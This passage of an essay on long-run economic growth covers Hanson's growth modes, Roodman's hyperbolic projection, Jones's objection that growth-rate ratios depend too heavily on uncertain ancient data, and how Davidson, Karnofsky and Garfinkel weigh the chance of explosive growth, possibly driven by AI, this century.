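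Hanson's jumps also have something in common with a hyperbola. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* suggests that each mode starts when the previous one reaches a certain scale, so farming could begin only once there were enough hunters, and industry only once there were enough farmers. Growth would then depend on size, but speed up in steps. In the three-mode version, output doubles 8.9 times under hunting before growth becomes 2^7.9 times faster, which corresponds to a B of about 0.9. The step from farming to industry gives almost the same value. Roodman noted that if such steps continued without end, output would still become infinite at a finite date. Hanson expected physical limits to take effect within a few decades of the next transition.

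Benjamin Jones objects to forecasts based on ratios of growth rates because the ratios are sensitive to the ancient figures. An increase from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, but if the earlier rate was 0.03 percent, it is a hundredfold, and if growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite. He thinks the record establishes only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, which is no precedent for 30 percent. Davidson agrees that the ratios are sensitive and is less inclined to rely on them as a result. But he points out that an economist in 1600 who reasoned in percentage points would have wrongly dismissed growth of 3 percent. He proposes using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude rates close to zero.

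Jones's objection applies especially to Hanson, because his doubling time for the hunting era depends on very uncertain prehistoric population figures. It also applies to B, which measures how many times faster growth becomes as the economy gets larger. Bad ancient data are therefore a problem for forecasts based on jumps as well as those based on a smooth curve.

Holden Karnofsky used Roodman's projection in a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. If better data showed separate growth modes instead, he would turn to Hanson's extrapolation, which also gives a good chance of explosive growth this century. He admits that his case would then be somewhat weaker, and that there is no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern.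 His economic argument that AI could speed up growth would remain, because it does not depend on the historical record.

Garfinkel made a similar concession. He thought that if growth has jumped twice, a natural estimate of the chance that it will jump at least once more is above 50 percent. But that estimate covers all future time. If jumps are equally likely in any year, two in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 2 percent per century. If they instead depend on how much the economy has grown, another could come soon, because output has doubled more than six times since 1820, and Hanson's farming mode lasted only about seven and a half doublings.
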